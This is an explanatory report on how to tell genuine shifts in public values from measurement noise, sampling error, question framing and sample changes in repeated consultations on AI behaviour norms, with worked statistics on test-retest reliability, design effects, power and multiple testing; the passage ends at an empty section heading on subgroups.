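# Telling real value change from survey noise and framing effects in repeated public consultations on AI norms

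## What is being compared when the public is asked twice about AI norms?

Public consultations on AI norms are surveys and structured discussions in which AI developers and public-interest groups ask people how AI systems should behave. The questions range from broad ones, such as whether people trust a chatbot to act in their interest, to narrow ones, such as how they would rank four possible replies to a politically loaded request. The organisers use the answers to revise the written rules for their models and to build tests of the models' behaviour.

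Several organisers now consult the public in rounds, where a round is one complete occasion on which people answer. Two rounds almost never give the same result. The public may have changed its mind about right and wrong, but often a change in the consultation would be enough to explain the difference, such as a reworded question or a different mix of participants. Survey researchers were working on how to tell these explanations apart long before public consultations on AI began.

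### The consultations and their questions

Public consultation on AI norms is recent. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a way to train models on the values of a chosen population. In 2023 and 2024 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, held a series of "alignment assemblies" for audiences, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that had committed to take the results into account.

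OpenAI keeps its rules for model behaviour in a public document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a few of these are hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, while a larger number are defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something different. OpenAI ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, then published a fuller exercise in August 2025.

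For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI chose prompts for which the ideal reply was a matter of opinion. Participants ranked four candidate replies to each prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, the "Model Spec Ranker", rank the same replies according to the written rules. The participants' rankings and the Ranker's agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

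Disagreements between the Ranker and the participants led to proposed changes to the Spec through two procedures. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept the drafts that brought the Ranker's orderings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the material and wrote proposals, and a model compared them with the participants' stated reasons. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, deferring others, and setting others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. They did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI acknowledges that the orderings depend on which model does the ranking, so a second round with a newer Ranker could produce new disagreements even if every participant gave the same answers.

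OpenAI published the closest thing to a second round in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) brought back 685 of the original participants and added 297 new ones. For each of 140 prompts, people ranked three replies: the one the first crowd had liked best, a rewrite guided by criteria the crowd had written or rated, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. The study tested whether the criteria predict preferences, and they did in a little over 60% of paired comparisons. It is of little use for measuring change over time because two of the three replies were new. The old favourite may have lost first place because a new reply was better, even if people's values had not changed.

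The Collective Intelligence Project designed its *Global Dialogues* to be repeated. They are online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, run with the recruitment service Prolific and the discussion platform Remesh. The plan for each dialogue combined scenarios, questions from partner organisations, and a set of benchmark questions to ask every time. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds, held every other month, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Other publications give different counts. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) lists between 971 and 1,280 participants a round, about 7,500 in all, while the project's *Democracy and AI* reports six dialogues and over 10,000 participants for 2025.

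Some of the benchmark questions did recur. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports three rounds between March and August 2025, with roughly 1,000 people in each. In each successive round, slightly more respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. This is a repeat measurement, but it is weak evidence of a trend, because three rounds would come out in rising order about one time in six even if opinion had not moved. The question also concerns trust in AI, which is only loosely related to how a model should behave.

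The same statement also shows how easily opinion can appear to shift. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37% of people agreed with it. *Democracy and AI* reports 58% for a nearly identical statement about "local elected representatives". But elsewhere the organisation gives 58% as the share of people who trust chatbots more than elected representatives, so *Democracy and AI* is probably loosely paraphrasing a different question. A reader who treated the two publications as two rounds of the same survey would see a 21-point shift even if nobody had changed their mind.

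For 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project announced longitudinal panels and a first annual index of trust and expectations. The clearest repetition that year is a US academic survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which put a core set of AI questions to 1,330 adults in February and March and to 1,320 in June and July. Anthropic (2026) has started a larger series, the Anthropic Public Record, with a first round of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. The company treats this round as a baseline and intends to repeat it regularly while letting its scope evolve, so only the questions it keeps will support a comparison. Most of the questions concern hopes, fears and government regulation. Stanford HAI (2026) also reports a series on general attitudes, which tracks agreement about AI products from 2022 to 2025.

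The repeated questions these programmes have published are mostly about trust and mood. Developers would most like to track norms of model behaviour, but a worked example of that has to be invented.

### An invented shift

Suppose an organisation asks 1,000 people whether they agree with 60 statements, and later puts the same statements to 1,000 people again. One statement reads: "An AI system should help with a legal request even if it thinks the choice is bad for the user." In the first round, 54% of respondents agree with it, compared with 60% in the second.

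The statement sets a person's freedom to make their own choices against concern for that person's welfare. A developer could turn it into a default, so that a model would help an adult plan a reckless but lawful investment, perhaps with a warning. A developer who sees the six points might well conclude that the public wants less paternalism than it used to.

What we can learn from the six points depends first on whether the organisation drew a fresh sample of a thousand people the second time or went back to the same people. The first design is a repeated cross-section and the second is a panel.

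A repeated cross-section shows only the net movement of a population. Suppose the same 1,000 people had answered twice, and the number who agreed rose from 540 to 600. This could mean that 60 people moved from disagreeing to agreeing and nobody moved the other way, or that 200 moved towards agreement and 140 moved away from it. The first pattern looks like a modest drift in one direction, and the second like a public that is unsettled about the question. A researcher can't tell which happened from two separate samples, but can use a panel to count the moves in each direction and check whether the people who moved had something in common, such as having started to use AI at work.

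Panels have problems too, because members drop out and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Answering once may also affect how people answer the next time. Some of the 340 moves in the second pattern would come from people who answer the same question differently on different days without having reconsidered anything. And a panel recruited only once misses people who have since become part of the adult population, whom a fresh sample would include.

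The terms used to describe these surveys can mislead readers about whether the same people answered each time. Hadfield and Konya describe Global Dialogues as a longitudinal survey, but its organisers recruit about 1,000 participants for each round, which makes it a repeated cross-section. The Annenberg researchers use a "probability-based online panel", a standing pool of randomly recruited people whom they can invite to take surveys. Readers cannot tell from that phrase alone whether the same individuals answered in both rounds.

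### What the six points are made of

Whichever design the organisation chose, the shift it observes is a sum:

**observed shift = value change + belief change + change in what the question means + change in who answers + change in method + chance**

Each term could produce the whole rise in the invented example.

| Term | How it could raise agreement from 54% to 60% |
|---|---|
| Value change | People give more weight to a user's freedom to choose, and less to protecting the user from harm. |
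| Belief change | People hear of AI systems misjudging what is good for users, and think the system's opinion less worth heeding. |
| Change in meaning | "Bad for the user" used to make people think of gambling debts. Now it makes them think of junk food. |
| Change in who answers | The second sample has more daily AI users, who agreed with the statement all along. |
| Change in method | The organisers move the statement so that it follows a run of questions about personal freedom. |
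| Chance | The second sample happens to include more people who agree. |

The components add up to the observed shift by construction. We start with the level of agreement expected under the first round's conditions, replace the first round's values with the second round's while holding everything else fixed, and record how much expected agreement changes. We then do the same for beliefs, meaning, respondents and method in turn, keeping the earlier replacements. By the end, all the conditions are those of the second round, so the steps add up to the whole expected change, and whatever remains of the observed shift is chance.

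When two things change between consultations, the effect attributed to each can depend on the order in which the changes are counted. Suppose a new wording raises agreement by 4 points among daily AI users and has no effect on anyone else, while the share of daily users in the sample grows from 30% to 50%. If the wording change is counted first, its effect is 1.2 points, because it applies to the old sample. If it is counted after the sample change, its effect is 2 points. The 0.8-point difference results from the two changes together, and no calculation can attribute it to one alone. Consultations should therefore avoid changing two things at once.

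The six-point change is the sum of six unknown terms, and the two percentages alone are not enough to separate them. The consultation's design has to make that possible, either by keeping something the same in both rounds, such as the wording or platform, so that its term is zero, or by measuring the term separately. Some terms can be positive and others negative, so they can cancel out. If the result is 54% in both rounds, a real rise of six points could have been offset by a new platform that lowers the result by six points, so an unchanged result needs as much checking as a rise.

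Consultations built around discussion have an additional source of error, because discussion changes people's views. Anthis and colleagues had 746 participants help divide an AI safety budget through three different processes. Participants revised their policy views after each process, and revised them more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an AI agent spoke for them. An organiser who switched from one format to the other between rounds could easily mistake the effect of the format for a trend.

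### When a shift counts as a change in values

Value change, the first term in the sum, needs a definition strict enough to exclude the other terms. It is a lasting change in how much weight people give to moral considerations, with their factual beliefs and the meaning of the question held fixed.

"Lasting" excludes reactions to last week's news. The definition refers to "weight" because almost everyone thinks freedom and welfare both matter, but people differ over which should give way and by how much. The clause about factual beliefs is the most contestable part. Someone who stops trusting an AI system's judgement, and therefore wants it to do as it is told, has changed their view of the norm for good reason, and in ordinary speech people might say their values had changed. The narrower definition is still more useful because the two kinds of change call for different responses. Improving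 the systems' judgement could bring agreement back to 54% if people agree with the statement because they think that judgement is poor, but not if they agree because they have come to care more about being left to choose.

The average can change even if no individual changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with other priorities reach adulthood. Researchers call this cohort replacement, and it is a real change in a society's values that a good sample will reflect. It is separate from the term for who answers, which covers changes in the sample when the population has stayed the same.

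### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose the six points came from moving the statement to a new place in the questionnaire. The rise would then be an artifact, a shift produced by how the organisers collected or processed the answers. A developer who mistakes it for a change in values would relax the default, and a very large number of users would get a model that more readily helps them do things it predicts they will regret, which nobody asked for. The next round may not expose the mistake, since the statement will still be in its new position and agreement will again be near 60%.

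The opposite mistake, dismissing a real change as noise, is harder to see. A developer who distrusts surveys can always find a reason to attribute a six-point shift to noise, and can do so again in the next round. The rules then continue to reflect public opinion as it was when they were first written, and further consultations can't change them. It makes more sense to require more evidence when more is at stake than to require it for every change. A uniformly higher bar would reduce overreactions to noise but cause developers to miss more real changes. OpenAI already does something like this when it says that public input is less likely to change a rule that ranks higher in the Spec's order of authority. Moderate evidence can justify adjusting a default that users can override and the developer can restore next month, but not changing a hard rule.

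## How often do people change their moral answers when nothing has changed?

Before treating the 340 moves in the invented panel as changes of mind, an organiser needs to know how many to expect from people who have not reconsidered anything.

To find out, researchers ask the same people the same question twice, so close together that few will have had reason to change their answers. A question's test-retest reliability is how closely the two sets of answers agree. Some of the most detailed evidence for moral questions comes from studies of kidney transplants, which researchers ran to learn whether developers can safely train AI systems on people's moral choices.

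### Who should get the kidney?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which patient should receive the one available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs a session, for up to ten sessions in two weeks. The researchers repeated six of the pairs, swapping the patients and reordering their features to make the pairs harder to recognise. The two studies were small, with 19 and 52 people in the final analyses.

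In the larger study, three of the repeated pairs were easy, and people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. The other three divided the participants, who departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. For controversial pairs across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues give a range of about 10–18% in their abstract and 10–15% in their discussion. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

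Carelessness does not seem to explain these changes. A window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in under 2% of trials. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one of the pairs, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. Participants changed their answers most often when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Some may have been indifferent, in which case choosing a different patient on a different day is not really inconsistent.

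In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with more people and eight features per patient. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. For each repeated pair, a person's dominant response is the patient they chose most often. Response stability is the share of presentations on which they chose that patient, so it lies between 50% and 100%. The remainder, response instability, averaged between 6% and 20% and was higher for pairs with more trade-offs. The people who stayed were probably more careful than those who dropped out or failed the attention checks, so an ordinary consultation may well get noisier answers.

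A two-round panel would show more movement than these percentages suggest, because either of a person's two answers may be the unusual one. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will give two different answers in 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%, of pairs. If everyone in the invented panel were that unsteady, about 240 of the 1,000 would change sides between rounds, roughly 120 in each direction. The total would be somewhat lower if a few people did most of the wavering. Noise at a constant rate could therefore account for most of the 340 moves. On average, though, it would produce about as many moves towards agreement as away from it, so the excess of 60 towards agreement needs another explanation, which may be luck.

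### Models that drift apart

Six repeated pairs reveal little about how a person weighs one consideration against another. Keswani and colleagues therefore used all 60 answers from each session to fit a statistical model of the person's choices. They then had the models from two different sessions predict the person's choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is the agreement between the two sets of predictions, corrected for chance:

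**model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A value of 1 means the two models always make the same prediction, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. Models from sessions further apart in time tended to agree less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Models fitted to different sessions of the same person will inevitably disagree somewhat, because 60 answers are too few to determine exactly how anyone decides. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much disagreement to expect by simulating people who followed fixed rules without exception. Models of the same simulated person agreed on 89% of pairs. Models of the same real person agreed on 80%, only a little more than the 73% for models of two different people.

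Boerstler and colleagues interpret the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the models would also disagree if a person's priorities stayed the same and they only wavered on close calls. The weak decline in agreement over time is better evidence of drift, because constant wavering would cause as much disagreement after two days as after eight.

Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups:

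| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of each session | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer as time went on |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then narrowed down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

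A median split produces groups whether or not distinct types of people exist, so these groups may just be regions of a continuum. The narrowing in the top two rows has two plausible explanations. People may have grown tired and stopped reading most of the information, in which case their early answers better reflect what they think. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them over a few hundred choices, in which case their later answers do. Both explanations predict the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't separate fatigue from reflection using choices alone, and need to ask people for their reasons.

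People whose answers are unstable are also harder to model. The researchers trained neural networks on some of each person's choices and tested them on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers were unstable on both measures than for people whose answers were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers fine-tuned on everyone's answers together. In the group that was unstable on both measures, errors also tended to increase as people made more choices after the ones used for training.

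### Dilemmas and questionnaires

People also change their answers to other moral questions. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six sacrificial dilemmas, in which causing one person's death would save five others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later. They changed 49% of their ratings, by almost two points on average, and 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not".

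Most of the changes do not look like considered changes of mind. They generally did not last into a third round, and only 16% of the 241 people in that round said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas. Some of that 16% had not changed any of their ratings, so asking people for their reasons, as Keswani and colleagues recommend, will not always show what happened.

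The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66. Under standard assumptions, a retest correlation is the share of the variation in answers that reflects lasting differences between people, so about a third of the variation here was momentary. The correlation can be misleading on its own. It was lower for the Transplant dilemma (0.61) than for the Baby dilemma (0.74), even though people changed only 30% of their Transplant ratings and 51% of their Baby ratings. This is probably because most people gave Transplant similar ratings, so there were few lasting differences between them. The share of people who changed their answer is therefore worth reporting alongside the correlation.

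Answers to established questionnaires are not clearly more stable. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite retest correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 from its developers, but 0.46 to 0.75 from another team. By convention, psychologists often treat 0.70 as adequate. An earlier paper, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), found that responses to sacrificial dilemmas and two moral questionnaires were about equally stable. None of these figures comes from questions about how AI systems should behave, so a consultation on AI norms would have to measure the stability of its own questions.

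### Is there an opinion behind the answer?

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what unstable answers mean. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on these issues and made up an answer when asked. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes.

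Party loyalty was far more stable than any policy opinion. The least stable answers concerned the roles of government and private business in areas like housing, a question that Converse thought most people had never considered outside the interview. Most people may also never have considered whether an AI system should help with a legal request that it thinks is bad for the user.

Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the questions could be at fault. People with firm opinions may still answer a vague question differently on different occasions, and when Achen corrected for this kind of error statistically, opinions looked much steadier. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they can fit the same data. Suppose 30% of people have a fixed opinion and the other 70% toss a coin each time. Then 65% will take the same side twice, which is Converse's 13 in 20. The result would also be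 65% if everyone had a fixed opinion and the survey recorded it wrongly about 23% of the time.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged each person's answers to many related questions. The averages were much more stable than the single answers, which supports the measurement-error account because errors in different questions should partly cancel when averaged.

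A third possibility is that people have several opinions at once. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that most people have conflicting views on most political issues, and answer survey questions from whatever ideas come to mind at that moment. This explains both why answers vary over time and why small changes to a questionnaire can affect them. For example, a person might value both a user's freedom and a user's welfare, and answer differently depending on which they had thought about most recently.

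Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, point out that averaging answers reduces random variation from any source, including people wavering in their views. More stable averages therefore do not prove that bad questions caused the instability. They looked at whether people knew where the parties or candidates stood on each issue. On scales averaging four economic questions, the correlation over time was 0.82 for people who placed the parties or candidates correctly on all four questions and 0.34 for people who got all four wrong. If bad questions were the main problem, averaging should have made both groups' scores stable. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

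This is good evidence that much of the instability is in the opinions themselves, at least in party politics. The kidney studies seem to fit Zaller and Feldman best, because people were almost perfectly consistent on easy pairs and slowed down when they gave an unusual answer, which someone answering at random would have no reason to do. The finding about parties is discouraging for AI norms, because few people can look to a party for a position on how paternalistic a chatbot should be. They may therefore lack something that steadies opinion on older issues.

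The organiser's remedy depends on which account is right. If people have opinions that the survey measures badly, clearer questions and longer scales will help. If people are torn, their answers are still informative, but a shift may only mean that more people had one side of the conflict in mind that month. If they have no opinion, there is nothing to track.

### How far one person has to move

Some consultations will want to follow individuals, for example to find out who became more permissive about AI and ask them why. For this they need the standard error of measurement, which is the typical size of the momentary error in one person's answer:

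**standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − r)**

SD is the standard deviation of the answers across people, and r is the retest correlation. A person's change between rounds contains two errors, one from each answer, so its standard error is larger by a factor of √2. If the errors are roughly normal, 95% of purely random changes will fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero. This gives the minimum detectable change for an individual:

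**individual minimum detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement**

The following table assumes a seven-point scale on which answers have a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Retest correlation | Standard error of measurement | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 1.47 | 4.1 points |
| 0.66 | 1.17 | 3.2 points |
| 0.82 | 0.85 | 2.4 points |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.8 points |

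The correlation for the sacrificial dilemmas was 0.66. At that level, a person's rating would have to move by four points, say from 2 to 6, before we could treat the change as more than ordinary wavering. The average rating change in that study was less than half as large. Even with this strict threshold, about 5% of people whose views have not changed will cross it by chance, or about 50 people in a panel of 1,000 where nobody has changed.

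Averaging a person's answers to several questions about the same norm lowers the threshold for treating a change as real. With four equally reliable questions whose errors are independent, averaging halves the error, so the threshold on the original seven-point scale falls from 3.2 points to 1.6. This kind of threshold can't be applied to a single yes-or-no answer, which doesn't show how large a change is. One person's switch from agreeing to disagreeing is therefore weak evidence that their values changed.

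These thresholds apply to individuals. The average of 1,000 people's answers can be precise even when each person's answer is not, although it still has sampling error.

### Extreme answers drift back

Random error also creates a false pattern when an organiser singles out people by their first answers. Anyone who gave an extreme answer probably had an error that pushed them in that direction, and the next error is unlikely to be as large. Their second answers will therefore tend to be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. When the average and the spread stay the same in both rounds, a standard approximation is:

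**expected second answer = average + r × (first answer − average)**

When answers average 4 and have a retest correlation of 0.66, people who answered 7 in the first round will average about 6 in the second, and people who answered 1 will average about 2. If an organiser sends the firmest opponents of a rule an explanation of it and asks them again a month later, their opposition will soften by about a point even if none of them opened the message. Other people will have moved to the ends of the scale, so the overall distribution will look the same. The organiser can allow for this effect by sending the explanation to a random half of the opponents and comparing the two halves.

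The ends of the scale may add to the problem, because someone who answered 7 can only move down. In a master's thesis, *The Geometry of Belief Change*, Epstein (2025) analysed three two-round panels and found that people moved away from the nearest end of the scale more than regression to the mean would predict. This is a single analysis, and participants in two of the panels received new evidence between rounds, but it is another reason not to treat the softening of extreme opinions as strong evidence of real change.

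Regression to the mean affects statements and model replies as well as people. If an organiser repeats only the five statements that produced the most surprising results, those results will tend to be less surprising the second time. In OpenAI's CoVal study, some of the earlier favourites put to a second vote would have won the first time partly by luck, so we should expect them to do slightly worse even if nobody's preferences changed.

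### Why random errors don't always cancel

Individual errors cancel out in a large sample only when equal numbers of people err in each direction. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people truly agree with a statement, and 15% of all answers flip at random. Then 105 of the 700 who agree will be counted as disagreeing, but only 45 of the 300 who disagree will be counted as agreeing, so the survey will show 64% agreement instead of 70%.

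Now suppose that only 5% of answers flip in the second round, perhaps because the organisers shortened the questionnaire or screened out careless participants. This time 35 people flip away from agreement and 15 flip towards it, and the survey reports 68%. Agreement has apparently risen by four points, although nobody has changed their mind. A larger sample won't help, since it would only estimate the wrong figures more precisely. With e as the proportion of answers that flip, the general formula is:

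**observed share = true share × (1 − e) + (1 − true share) × e**

Random flips pull every result towards 50%, so results move away from 50% again when the second round has fewer flips. A view that 30% of people truly hold would appear to fall from 36% to 32% in the same two rounds. So if a consultation repeats 60 statements and nearly every majority has grown, with the lopsided results moving most, the organiser should suspect a drop in noise before concluding that the public has become more united.

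The invented rise from 54% to 60% is harder to explain this way because it starts so close to 50%. If the true figure were 60% in both rounds, the proportion of flipped answers would have to fall from 30% to zero to produce that rise, and 30% is well above the average instability in the kidney studies. Noise can also hide part of a real change. When 15% of answers flip in both rounds, a true rise of ten points appears as a rise of seven.

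An organiser can estimate the flip rate by asking some of the same people about a few statements again about a week later. If 25.5% of them change their answer, and flips are independent and equally likely in both directions, the flip rate is 15%. The organiser can then recover the true share from the observed 64%: (0.64 − 0.15) / (1 − 2 × 0.15) = 0.70. Each round needs its own retest, because correcting with the old flip rate would leave the false rise in place.

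## How large must a shift be before chance is an unlikely explanation?

If an organiser had recruited a different 1,000 people, the result would have been slightly different. This is sampling error, and it would remain even if everyone answered consistently. Of the six terms in the sum, chance is the easiest to estimate, because its typical size depends mainly on how many people answered. The calculation uses the spread of the answers people actually gave, which already includes individual wavering, so wavering needs no separate allowance.

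### The error in a difference

The standard error of a percentage is the typical distance between a sample's result and the result from the whole population. For a share p and a sample of n people it is √[p(1 − p)/n], which comes to about 1.6 points in each round of the invented consultation. When the two samples are separate, their errors are independent, and the variances add up:

**standard error of a difference = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]**

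If 54% of 1,000 people agree in one survey and 60% of another 1,000 agree in the next, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points. Dividing the six-point rise by 2.2 gives a z-score of 2.7. If opinion had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 7 times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the change is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 10.3 points.

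When two polls of 1,000 people each give results near 50%, the margin of error for the change between them is 4.4 points. Readers often judge a change by the margin printed with a single poll, which is 1.96 standard errors, or 3.1 points. This is too lenient because the margin for a change is larger by a factor of √2, so a four-point shift exceeds the single-poll margin but is still unremarkable. Other readers check whether the two polls' intervals overlap, which is too strict. The intervals around 54% and 60% overlap slightly, although the difference between them has a z-score of 2.7.

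A change in the gap between two answers must be larger still before chance is an unlikely explanation. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the example of two polls, each with a 3-point margin of error for each candidate's support. The margin is about 6 points for one candidate's lead over the other, and about 8 for the change in that lead between the two polls. The same applies to net agreement, the share who agree minus the share who disagree.

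Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier. The September poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin for the change is roughly 4 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a one-point fall to a seven-point rise. The 39% was also the highest figure since the question began in March, but if the pollsters asked every month, the latest of seven readings would be the highest one time in seven by chance, even if opinion had not changed. Concern may well be growing. As Pew Research Center points out, a series of small rises can establish a trend that no two polls could show alone.

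### Weighting shrinks the sample

These calculations assume a simple random sample, but few surveys have one. Some kinds of people are easier to reach than others, so researchers give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. *Institutions of Democracy National Panel* (Su, Boote and Olzinski, 2024) describes how the survey firm SSRS did this for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel. In the first wave, 52% of respondents had a college degree, compared with 36% of adult citizens. Weighting lowered the 52% to 38%.

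The cost is a less precise estimate, because the result now depends heavily on a few people's answers. The design effect measures the loss. For respondents with weights w, Su and colleagues calculate it as:

**design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²**

If half the sample has a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the design effect is 1.25, and 1,000 interviews give the same precision as 800 from a simple random sample. The standard error grows by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect.

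The Annenberg survey of summer 2026 had a design effect of 1.67. With the same figure in both rounds of the invented consultation, each thousand people would count as about 600. The standard error of the difference would rise to 2.9 points, and z would fall to 2.1 (p = 0.036). Leaving out the weights to avoid this would restore the imbalance they were meant to correct. If the participants are volunteers from a paid survey site, even the weighted calculation doesn't account for any bias from who volunteers.

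Design effects can be larger than this. The Economist/YouGov (2025) reported a margin of error of 3.4 points for a poll of 1,644 adults. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.4 points, so the design effect was about 2. A change between two such polls would need to reach nearly five points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This threshold is useful for judging headlines such as YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), especially when the earlier poll was taken only a few weeks before.

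### Shifts that a survey will miss

The 5% threshold limits false alarms, but says nothing about how many real changes a survey will overlook. Suppose opinion truly moves by 4.4 points, exactly the threshold for two samples of 1,000. Sampling error will push the observed shift below 4.4 about half the time, and the organiser will miss it. The chance of detecting a real shift of a given size is the survey's power. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires the real shift to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

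**group minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the difference**

The threshold for a single person's change uses 1.96 alone, so it would miss half of real changes of exactly that size. The table below gives the minimum detectable change in percentage points for results near 50%.

| People per round | Simple random samples | Design effect of 1.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.9 | 11.4 |
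| 1,000 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 2,000 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 5,000 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many people. With 1,000 people per round, a consultation will detect a real four-point shift only 43% of the time and a three-point shift 27%. Most existing consultations are around this size, so when one reports no significant change, opinion may still have moved by several points.

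Low power also exaggerates the changes that reach significance. If the true shift is three points and only results above 4.4 points count as significant, every significant rise overstates the shift by more than 1.4 points. An organiser who bases the size of a policy response on the first significant result will probably overreact, even when the direction is right.

### Asking the same people again

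Returning to the same people makes a change easier to detect. Someone who strongly favours user freedom will probably favour it in both rounds, so whether the sample has slightly too many such people matters less. Both percentages will be too high, and the difference between them will be about right. If r is the correlation between people's answers in the two rounds, and the spread of answers is similar in both, then:

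**standard error of a change in a panel ≈ standard error for separate samples × √(1 − r)**

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the error by 29%, which is as good as doubling the number of people in each round. For yes-or-no answers, the organiser can also work directly from the number of people who changed sides:

**z = (moves towards agreement − moves away) / √(all moves)**

If people in the invented panel were only wavering, about 170 of the 340 moves would go each way, with a standard deviation of about 9. In fact, 200 people moved towards agreement and 140 moved away, which gives a z-score of 3.3 and a p-value of 0.001, so chance is a poor explanation for the excess of 60. If 60 people had moved towards agreement and nobody had moved away, z would be 7.7. A panel therefore has less advantage over fresh samples when more people waver.

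### Sixty statements at once

The calculations so far have treated the statement about legal requests as if it were the only one. The organisation asked about 60, and the six-point rise may have attracted attention because it was one of the largest. Even if no opinions had changed, testing 60 statements at the 5% level would produce three significant shifts on average. If the answers to different statements were independent, the chance of at least one such shift would be 95%. Since the same people answer all 60, the false alarms will tend to cluster, with none in some rounds and perhaps six or seven in others.

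Suppose opinion has really moved by six points on five of the statements and not at all on the other 55. We would expect to detect about four of the five real shifts, along with about three false ones. Around two in five of the "significant" changes would therefore be noise, even though each passed a test with a 5% error rate. Ordinary opinion polls have the same problem. In one September poll, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked registered voters more than 40 numbered questions, several with many parts.

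The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 60 statements must then reach a p-value of 0.00083, or a z-score of 3.34. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the whole consultation at or below 5%. The six-point rise, with a p-value of 0.007, does not meet the corrected threshold. Two samples of 1,000 would need a shift of about 7.4 points to meet it, or 9.5 with the Annenberg design effect. Even the panel with 200 moves one way and 140 the other falls slightly short.

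Bonferroni is a demanding standard. It would catch a real six-point shift in only about a quarter of consultations of this size. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share among the reported changes. The organiser ranks the 60 p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own cut-off:

**cut-off for rank k = 0.05 × k / 60**

The organiser then finds the last p-value on the list that is at or below its cut-off, and reports that change and every change ranked above it. On average, no more than 5% of the reported changes should be false, provided the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. If the rise in support for user freedom has the smallest p-value of the 60, its cut-off is the Bonferroni one and it fails, but if eight other statements had smaller p-values, its cut-off would be 0.0075 and it would pass.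 The cut-off is looser in the second case because when many statements have moved convincingly, a moderately convincing change is less likely to be a fluke.

Organisers can avoid much of this penalty by choosing the most important statements in advance. Suppose the organisation had preregistered five statements, publicly naming them as its main tests before the second round. The Bonferroni threshold would be 0.01, and the six-point rise would pass in simple random samples, but not with the design effect. The other 55 statements could still suggest shifts to test in a third round. This is probably the best arrangement for a regular consultation, because the next round provides fresh data and only a few candidates need testing.

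### Searching through subgroups

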